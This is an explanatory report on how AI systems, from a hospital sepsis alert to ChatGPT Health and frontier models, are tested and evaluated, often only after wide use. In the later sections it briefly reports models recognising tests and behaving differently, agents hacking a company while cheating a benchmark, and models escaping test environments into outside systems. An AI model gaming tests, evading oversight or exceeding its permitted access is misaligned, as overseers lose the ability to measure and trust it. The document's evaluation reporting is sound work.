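The speed of AI adoption varies by field and by firm size. Bengio and colleagues report that developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release. In health care, systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into hospitals and training of doctors. Experts expect limited use of self-driving vehicles even in 2030. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60 per cent of workers worldwide, often lack the expertise, computers and money to install AI systems.

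Many firms also seem to adopt AI deliberately. Early in 2025, about 9 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they expected to be using AI within six months, and the share using it at the end of June matched this forecast (Federal Reserve, 2026), which would be less likely if firms were adopting AI in a panic.

Adoption has therefore been fastest in programming, where mistakes are relatively easy to find. A test can expose faulty code in seconds, but a missed tumour may go unnoticed for months, and regulators often require evidence before a hospital can install a medical AI system. This is good evidence against the claim that people generally rely on AI too early. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether the slower sectors will catch up quickly. Some expect visible gains to speed up adoption, while others think organisations and regulators need years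 to adapt, whatever the technology can do.

The delay in health care, though, applies to products that a regulator approves and a hospital installs. Doctors and patients can ask a general chatbot medical questions on the day it is released, and hospital adoption dates don't include that use. Goldman Sachs's small businesses are also moving towards using AI for work in which mistakes can cost more. According to The Tribune, the share of AI users using it for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18 per cent in 2024 to 42 per cent in 2026, while the share using it to write marketing material fell from 74 to 65 per cent.

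### What surveys and usage logs miss

People may overstate how carefully they check AI answers because checking sounds responsible. They may also misremember, or count a quick read-through as a check. A survey could reduce these errors by asking what people did to confirm the last AI answer they used, but it would still depend on their memory and honesty.

A company's usage logs avoid both problems, since they record what people typed and what the system replied. But they don't show what the user did next. The weekly total of 700 million users counts someone looking for a recipe the same as someone deciding whether to go to hospital. In the British medical trial, the chatbots named a relevant condition far more often than the participants did in their final answers, so someone reading only the logs would have concluded that most participants got useful help.

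Logs can also overstate harm, because the user may have spotted a wrong answer and closed the window. To measure reliance outside the laboratory, a researcher needs the system's answer, the decision that followed and some way of knowing which decision was right. Hospitals come closer than most organisations to having all three, because their records show what the staff did and what happened to the patient.

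## Systems tested only after people were using them

Hundreds of hospitals had one of the most widely installed AI systems in American medicine before outsiders published the main test of it, which hospital records made possible. Many AI medical devices and the driver assistance in Tesla cars have a similar history. Outsiders first tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, much sooner. The table gives the four dates for each.

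| System | Release | Widespread use | First prominent outside evaluation | First binding rule for that kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis alert | By 2018 | Hundreds of US hospitals by 2021 | June 2021 | January 2025: US duty to disclose how such models were developed |
| Tesla Autopilot | October 2015 | Standard equipment from April 2019 | January 2017, using Tesla's data | June 2021: US duty to report crashes |
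| AI medical devices | From 1995 | Differs by device | Often none published | 1976: US law on medical devices |
| ChatGPT Health | 7 January 2026 | From 23 July 2026, when all US adults became eligible | 23 February 2026 | No US rule required a review before launch |

### Epic's sepsis alert

Epic Systems sells software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. It also offered them a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours if untreated. The model updated its score every 15 minutes, and hospitals could set it to alert staff when the score passed a threshold.

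Epic measured the model's accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83. In June 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in JAMA Internal Medicine a test on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, which found 0.63. The table shows what would have happened at a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

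| | Patient had sepsis | Patient did not have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| Model raised no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had themselves noticed most of the 843 cases it caught. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics promptly, so the alert could have helped 7 per cent of all patients with sepsis.

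Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Tuning the threshold would change how many alerts staff received, but it could not raise the figure of 0.63, which doesn't depend on the threshold. A later study by Patrick Lyons and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in one network. A hospital that bought the model could not have assumed that either Epic's figure or Michigan's applied to its own patients.

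In 2024, Michigan researchers reported that the model's better scores may have come partly from its use of signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. When they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 62 per cent when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood test for infection, the model did about as well as guessing.

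These results concern the original model. Epic revised it in 2022, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data. Local training is sensible, but it makes a test at one hospital less useful for judging the version at another.

A weak predictor can still be useful in the right setting. In a randomised trial with about 600 patients at an emergency department in Cleveland, doctors and pharmacists who saw the original model's alerts gave antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours without them. This result is compatible with the Michigan study, which tested the model alone, because the Cleveland trial tested it together with a pharmacist who acted on its alerts.

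### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla released the steering function in October 2015. After a driver died using it in Florida in May 2016, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated. NHTSA found no defect and reported in January 2017 that crashes had fallen by almost 40 per cent after Tesla installed the steering function.

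This was an outside evaluation, but it used Tesla's data and turned out to be unreliable. Quality Control Systems, a small statistics firm, obtained the data and reported in 2019 that most of the cars' records did not show how far they had travelled before the installation. In the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59 per cent. Those cars may not have been typical, so this figure is no better than the earlier one as an estimate for all Teslas. But the firm's analysis removed the basis for the earlier figure.

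NHTSA opened another investigation in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. It closed the case in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It set aside about half of them, for reasons such as insufficient records or another driver being at fault. Of the remaining 467, it classed 211 as frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. Misuse apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. In the crashes with enough data for closer analysis, the hazard had often been visible for five seconds or more before the crash.

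NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. This is a large-scale example of people inferring performance from purpose, as Lee and See described. The name "Autopilot" may contribute to the gap. In a 2022 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, 42 per cent of regular Autopilot users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 12 per cent of regular users of Nissan's similar system, ProPILOT Assist. However, buyers of the two brands may differ in other ways.

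In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars in the United States by sending them a software update with more warnings to pay attention. Because crashes continued, NHTSA began examining in April 2024 whether the update was adequate. In October 2024 it opened an investigation into crashes in poor visibility involving Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious system, which also requires supervision. In October 2025 it opened another, covering about 2.9 million cars, into reports that the system had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road.

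After a decade of use, NHTSA had strong evidence of a particular kind of failure in Autopilot but no reliable estimate of whether the system makes driving safer or more dangerous overall. To calculate a crash rate, the regulator would need to know about every crash and the distance that cars travelled with the system on, but Tesla generally learns of a crash only if it is severe enough to set off equipment such as the airbags. Tesla's published figures for distance between crashes favour Autopilot, but drivers use it mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer anyway.

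### AI medical devices with official authorisation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States, must authorise many AI medical devices before companies can sell them. This binding rule long predates the products. But outsiders cannot always see evidence of how an authorised device performs on patients, because many devices qualify by being substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

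Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024), writing in Nature Medicine, searched for published clinical validation of 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to 2022. They found none for 226 of them, or 43 per cent. Only 22 of the devices had been tested in a randomised trial.

A broader audit, published in JAMA Network Open in 2025, covered the 903 devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. It used the summaries that the FDA publishes when it authorises a device. According to the summaries, 505 devices (56 per cent) had a clinical performance study and 218 (24 per cent) did not. For the remaining 180, the summaries were unclear. The two audits used different sources and definitions, so comparing them doesn't show whether testing improved. The FDA's list had passed 1,200 devices by the middle of 2025, so even the larger audit omits several hundred.

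A device with no published study may still have been tested. The company may have given the FDA data that it never published, and a program that measures distances on a scan may need only a technical check. But a hospital can't use unpublished data to compare two products. A 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum examined 950 authorised AI devices and found that 60 had been recalled, with about 43 per cent of the recalls coming within a year of authorisation. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. However, companies with more resources may both run more studies and make better devices, so the missing validation may not itself have caused the recalls.

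### The launch of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate space within ChatGPT on 7 January 2026, where users could connect their medical records and fitness app data. More than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. OpenAI said that more than 260 doctors had worked on the product over two years and that it had evaluated the underlying model with HealthBench, a set of conversations with marking schemes written by doctors. OpenAI created HealthBench itself, so the evaluation was not independent.

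How many people used the product at first is unclear. OpenAI gave access only to "a small group of early users" and put others on a waiting list. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the New York hospital group whose researchers tested the product, gives a figure of about 40 million people a day, but that probably includes everyone who asked ChatGPT about health, not just the product's users.

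The independent test of ChatGPT's dedicated health space came five months before widespread use, because OpenAI opened the space to all American adults only on 23 July. But by the time of the test, millions of people had already been getting health advice from ChatGPT for years. Users may hardly notice the difference between the dedicated space and ordinary ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 70 per cent of health conversations among people with early access took place outside the dedicated space.

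### How the Mount Sinai team tested it

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health on triage, which means judging how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage is advising more. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios covering 21 fields of medicine. Each had one version with only the symptoms and history, and another that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs, for a total of 60 case descriptions, or vignettes.

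They then varied whether the patient in each vignette was a man or a woman, whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient repeated a misleading opinion (such as a friend's remark that it was nothing serious), and whether the patient mentioned an obstacle to getting care (such as poor insurance). The 16 combinations of these details turned the 60 vignettes into 960 questions, and the researchers put each one to ChatGPT Health in a new conversation.

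For each vignette, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of care. Three doctors had independently decided the right level from clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely. They accepted two neighbouring levels as reasonable for half of the vignettes and only one level for the other half. The table shows the results for the vignettes with only one right level.

| Right level of care | Replies | Correct | Wrong |
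|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home and monitor | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8%, all too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 7.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6%, all not urgent enough |

In 33 of 64 replies (51.6 per cent), ChatGPT Health advised the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once. This figure made the headlines. Over-triage was more common, but ChatGPT Health never advised a patient who should have stayed at home to go to the emergency department.

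In the vignettes with two acceptable levels, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 13.3 per cent of cases when the patient repeated someone else's misleading reassurance or alarm, compared with 3.3 per cent otherwise. Nearly all of the new recommendations were still medically acceptable. In the vignettes with a single right answer, Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect.

They also tested whether a banner with an American suicide helpline number appeared when a patient described suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared for only four of 14 vignettes. One patient's message triggered it all 16 times when the message contained only his symptoms, and never when normal laboratory results were added. The banner also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. The effect of the laboratory results is harder to dismiss as a disagreement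 between doctors, because a safeguard should not depend on whether someone includes a normal blood test.

### Four vignettes and two illnesses

The 64 emergency replies came from only four vignettes describing two illnesses. One patient was a 36-year-old having an asthma attack who had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. The other was a young man with diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The table shows how many replies under-triaged each patient.

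| Emergency | Symptoms only | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

Asthma therefore accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health's replies often mentioned the warning signs in the asthma patient's results and then discounted them, for example because he could still speak in full sentences. The diabetes errors are odder, because they occurred only when the message included laboratory results that made the diagnosis clearer.

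Four of those five diabetes errors concerned Black patients and one a white patient. There were eight replies for each race, so the difference could be due to chance. Across all the cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference by race, but they could not rule out one large enough to matter.

The under-triage rate depended heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. In a supplementary test, they asked about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery, and ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in all 128 replies. Adding these to the original 64 replies would lower the under-triage rate from 52 per cent to 17. Neither figure estimates how often real users with emergencies receive bad advice, because the researchers did not select the cases to match what users ask. The results support the conclusion that in January 2026 ChatGPT Health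 recognised textbook emergencies but often failed on illnesses whose danger depends on how they are developing.

### A replication with different answer formats

The Mount Sinai team told the chatbot to choose one of four letters, base its answer only on the message and ask no questions, so that they could score every reply the same way. Users would not normally give these instructions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how far they affected the result. The researchers worked in Australia, where ChatGPT Health was not available, so they used general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

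In the first study, researchers wrote their own description of an asthma attack and asked each of five models about it 25 times with a letter as the required answer and 25 times with the model free to answer in its own words. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care when it had to reply with a letter, but recommended it all 25 times in its own words. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times by letter and 25 times in its own words, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so 6 and 25 times. Two models from Anthropic chose emergency care every time in both formats.

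This suggested that the letters had produced the errors, but the second study complicated that explanation. The researchers gave six models the original 60 vignettes in four formats. They also rewrote each vignette in the words a patient might use, and a doctor checked that this had not changed the facts or the urgency. The table shows the under-triage rate on the four emergency vignettes.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
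|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the original instructions | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | Letter only | 20.8% |

This time free text did worse than letters, partly because of the scoring. Two of the six language models in the test also read each free-text reply and assigned it to one of the four levels. Every reply they marked as under-triage was placed in the level for care within 24 to 48 hours. Many of these replies told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if a blood reading was high or the symptoms got worse. Across all the free-text replies, 60 per cent made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report. A nurse on a telephone line also gives advice that depends on what the patient reports next, but a test that ends after one message would score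 the nurse's opening advice as final.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the 51.6 per cent rate did not reproduce consistently across models. With the original wording and instructions, 8 of the six models' 48 replies under-triaged the patient, all for the asthma patient who gave only symptoms. But this does not rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, which ran on a small version of GPT-5 during the Mount Sinai test. The replication used leading models, which may have been better. It also used only one of the 16 versions of each vignette. On those versions, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergencies. That 25 per cent rate is a fairer comparison with the replication's 17 per cent than 51.6 per cent is, but one error in four cases is too little evidence for any comparison.

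The researchers' claims became more modest as they collected data. In the title of an earlier version, they blamed the format and "not model capability". In the present version, they say that format matters as well as capability. They also acknowledge that each format produced new replies, so a difference between formats could come from the advice or from the scoring.

Doctors still disagree about the asthma patient. The Mount Sinai doctors wrote that no experienced clinician would delay these cases. The doctor who audited the replication thought same-day care could be appropriate for someone who can still speak in full sentences. If the Mount Sinai doctors are right, nearly all the models share a dangerous fault, because the asthma vignette without test results produced under-triage in every format. If the auditor is right, most of the headline figure disappears. The Mount Sinai view has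 somewhat better support, because it comes from three doctors who worked from guidelines, while the auditor was one doctor looking at a small sample.

### OpenAI's response and the newer models

According to the trade newsletter Healthcare Brew, OpenAI said the study did not show how health conversations typically unfold and called it "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also welcomed independent research and said it updates its models continuously.

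The replication supports OpenAI's objection to the test's format, but it does not show that real conversations go better. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was lenient, because users often leave out symptoms and misapply good advice, as the British medical trial found. A chatbot can ask for missing details, but nobody has measured whether ChatGPT Health asks the right questions of someone having an asthma attack.

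OpenAI has replaced the model since the test. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in June that doctors rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, higher than replies written by other doctors, and found that the model missed fewer warning signs. By the July release, paying users had GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI describes as its strongest model for health. These claims may well be true, but OpenAI ran the comparisons and chose the conversations.

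Outside researchers have since tested newer chatbots on other cases and found much lower rates of under-triage. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems in July 2026 and had specialists assess the free-text replies without knowing which chatbot wrote them. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) used psychiatric cases in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* reports a test of another product, the Personal Health Assistant, with simulated patients.

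| Test | System | Emergency or urgent cases | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health, January 2026 | 4 vignettes, 64 replies | 51.6% |
| Xiao and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5 | 50 questions | 8% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 questions | 16% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Grok 4.1 | 50 questions | 22% |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 chatbots | 28 vignettes, 415 replies | 5.5% |
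| *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance* | Personal Health Assistant | 406 simulated patients | 6.9% |

The cases differ too much for the table to show that ChatGPT has improved. The ChatGPT-5.5 result is the closest match, because breathing problems include asthma, but that test used the ordinary chatbot without anyone's medical records. The 8 per cent rate is also based on only 4 errors in 50 questions.

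In the psychiatric test, 97 per cent of the chatbots' errors recommended care that was too urgent. A low rate of under-triage does not by itself show good judgement, because a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never under-triage anyone. When the chatbots missed an emergency, they always rated their confidence as high, so users could not have spotted the mistake from that rating.

Unlike the others, the Personal Health Assistant's test had a standard for success set in advance. The researchers required the rate of urgent under-triage to be below 5 per cent, even at the upper end of its statistical margin. The measured rate was 6.9 per cent, with a margin of 4.6 to 9.8, so the product failed. Without that limit, the same result could easily have been advertised as 93 per cent of urgent cases recognised.

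### Why no regulator had to review it first

American law treats software as a medical device largely according to its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating disease, which is judged mainly from the maker's own claims. OpenAI says it does not intend ChatGPT Health for diagnosis or treatment, so on that description it did not need FDA authorisation before the launch. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) notes that the main US health privacy law did not apply either, because it does not cover consumer health apps.

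The description is debatable. The same launch announcement says doctors helped shape how urgently the product encourages people to see a clinician, which is close to a definition of triage. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that such products work as triage tools regardless of their disclaimers, and suggest they may need a safety evaluation before sale, as medical devices do.

There is a reasonable case against making users wait for a review before launch. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real" because many people have limited access to care. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours. This is less striking than it sounds, since those clinic hours cover only nine hours of the day, but somebody awake with a pain at 2 a.m. may have no doctor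 to ask. Review before launch would also not have stopped people from asking ordinary ChatGPT the same question. The important comparison is between using the tool and what those people would otherwise have done, which the Mount Sinai test could not make because it had no human participants.

### What one test can establish

Showing that a system is reliable is much harder than showing that it can fail. One bad reply about an asthma attack proves that such replies occur, but showing that they are rare requires testing the system on many different emergencies.

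ChatGPT Health got all 128 replies about textbook emergencies right, but the emergencies were variations on four illnesses. If a system fails on a share *q* of emergencies, the chance that it handles *n* different ones correctly in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Four independent successes rule out only failure rates above 53 per cent, because at those rates such a run would occur less than one time in 20. By the same standard, 128 correct replies about unrelated emergencies would have ruled out rates above 2.3 per cent. To rule out a rate above 5 per cent, a tester would need 59 unrelated emergencies and no errors.

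The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. Epic later revised the sepsis model that the Michigan researchers measured, and Tesla has since updated the software in the cars whose crashes NHTSA reviewed up to 2023. The Mount Sinai team collected its 960 replies between 9 and 11 January and submitted the paper on 15 January. It was published 47 days after the launch, which is very fast for a medical journal, but the product ran on different models by the time every American adult could use it.

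Researchers could repeat this kind of test on each new version, since collecting the replies took three days. The Mount Sinai researchers plan to continue testing updated versions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a better test, in which researchers write the patient's answers in advance. A chatbot could then ask its questions before giving its final advice, and its opening reply would not be scored as if it were the last. It would still take a trial with patients to find out whether people follow the advice and are better off for it, but OpenAI released at least three new models for ChatGPT's users between March and July 2026 alone.

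## Why tests of new AI models arrive late

Testers of Epic's sepsis alert or Tesla's Autopilot know what the product is for. A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, has many uses, and people keep finding new ones after its release. The Mount Sinai team tested one product on one kind of medical question. Nobody could test everything people ask of a chatbot in the same way before its developer replaces the model.

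### One model, many uses

A good result on one task is weak evidence about a related one. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of current systems "jagged" because the systems answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggle to count the objects in an image or to recover from a basic error in a long piece of work. A person who can do advanced mathematics can nearly always count, so users who judge a model as they would a person will overestimate some of its abilities.

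As calculated earlier, a tester needs 59 unrelated cases without an error to rule out a failure rate above 5 per cent. Doing this for 200 different uses would take 11,800 cases, and the tester would have to start again with the next version. Concentrating on the most dangerous uses would save a lot of work, but the tester would have to guess which uses those are.

A model's score also depends on how much effort testers put into drawing out its abilities. Developers increasingly improve models after initial training, by refining them for particular tasks or letting them use more computing power for each answer, so a model may do better months after release than it did in early tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025 and expected that more effort to draw out their abilities would have raised their scores, according to TechCrunch's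 *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Early tests are therefore better evidence that a model can do something than that it can't.

### How benchmarks wear out

Testers save time by reusing benchmarks, but a benchmark stops being useful once the leading models get nearly everything right. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and that Epoch declared the set saturated. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch replaced the original problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026.

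AI models improved rapidly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent when different software, using features that OpenAI had designed, connected it to the puzzles. The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the comparable figure, but a buyer who saw only the 99.9 per cent score would think that AI had solved the puzzles.

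METR's best-known measure is reaching its limit. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. METR's figure for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was 214 minutes, before a change of method that lowered recent values by up to a fifth. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Testers can find the length at which a model fails half the time only if they have plenty of tasks that it fails. Those tasks are slow to make because testers have to time people doing them, which takes a month for a month-long task.

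Some benchmarks turn out to be faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, no longer measured coding ability well. Models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. It has since also withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark.

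Even a widely used benchmark can mislead. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which six developers decide how to spend their budgets, an evaluator publishes scores and 51 groups of customers choose a model. Over 40 rounds, the developers learned from their scores which abilities the benchmarks rewarded, and these differed somewhat from the abilities customers needed. Hiding the questions and their weights narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The researchers built the mismatch into the simulation and offer the results as hypotheses, so the study explains how scores might diverge from usefulness but doesn't measure how far they have.

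A saturated benchmark still proves that a model can do a certain kind of work, but it no longer gives testers an upper limit on the model's ability, which they need most when the ability is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is some evidence that companies can take precautions before they have conclusive test results.

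### Models that behave differently in tests

Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. If a model gives a harmful reply in 2 per cent of real conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will measure a rate of 0.2 per cent, a tenth of the true rate. Running twice as many tests will make them more confident in that figure without correcting it.

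The numbers are invented, but there is some evidence for the effect. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of being evaluated and overseen affected their behaviour. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models.

Some failures don't show up in benchmark scores because testers aren't looking for them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude models had escaped from test environments and entered the real systems of other organisations.

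Other problems show up only after release, because they depend on what people do with a model. Bengio and colleagues cite companies' own security analyses indicating that criminals and government-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. AI use in scams and blackmail is also well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or serious it is.

### Who holds the evidence

Developers test a model first because they have it first, and outsiders need an invitation to test it before release. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, it said that the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested o3 before launch. METR said it had less time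 with o3 and o4-mini than with earlier models.

These tests mostly concern severe dangers. For GPT-5, they covered long autonomous work, deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory experiments. They did not check, for example, whether GPT-5 gives sound advice about a rash.

Outside testers do not always have to wait for a model's release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company has just released a model. This makes sense because a developer's own staff may rely on a model before the public does. But each company approved which of its confidential information METR could publish.

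### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would work inside the company, check that it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for independent external auditors or evaluators.

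On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic can ask METR to black out information in categories agreed beforehand but cannot forbid publication. OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the companies' and evaluators' announcements, including Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and on two press reports, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI.

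| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk levels, incidents and safety practices | Six staff; no user data, legal information or model architecture |
| Anthropic | Accenture, a consulting firm | How Anthropic builds and deploys models | Anthropic pays, and the two already run a joint business group |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months; OpenAI chooses whom they may interview |
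| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site; only approved models, documents and researchers |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's programme gives evaluators far less access than employees have. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

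Relations between OpenAI's staff and outside evaluators were already strained. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with evaluators, while OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to tell evaluators what the official documents leave out.

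The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI has not kept its pledge, but he welcomes the programme because no law forced the company to run it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms, which give it some independence. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo Research can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

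The first large result from inside a laboratory shows how much such limits matter. METR spent 11 weeks from August to October, starting before Amodei's pledge, studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take a good part of METR's independent work on trust.

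Critics doubt that embedded evaluators are even independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, responds that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The stronger objection is the lack of authority, because a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave. Accenture's position is more awkward than METR's, because a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

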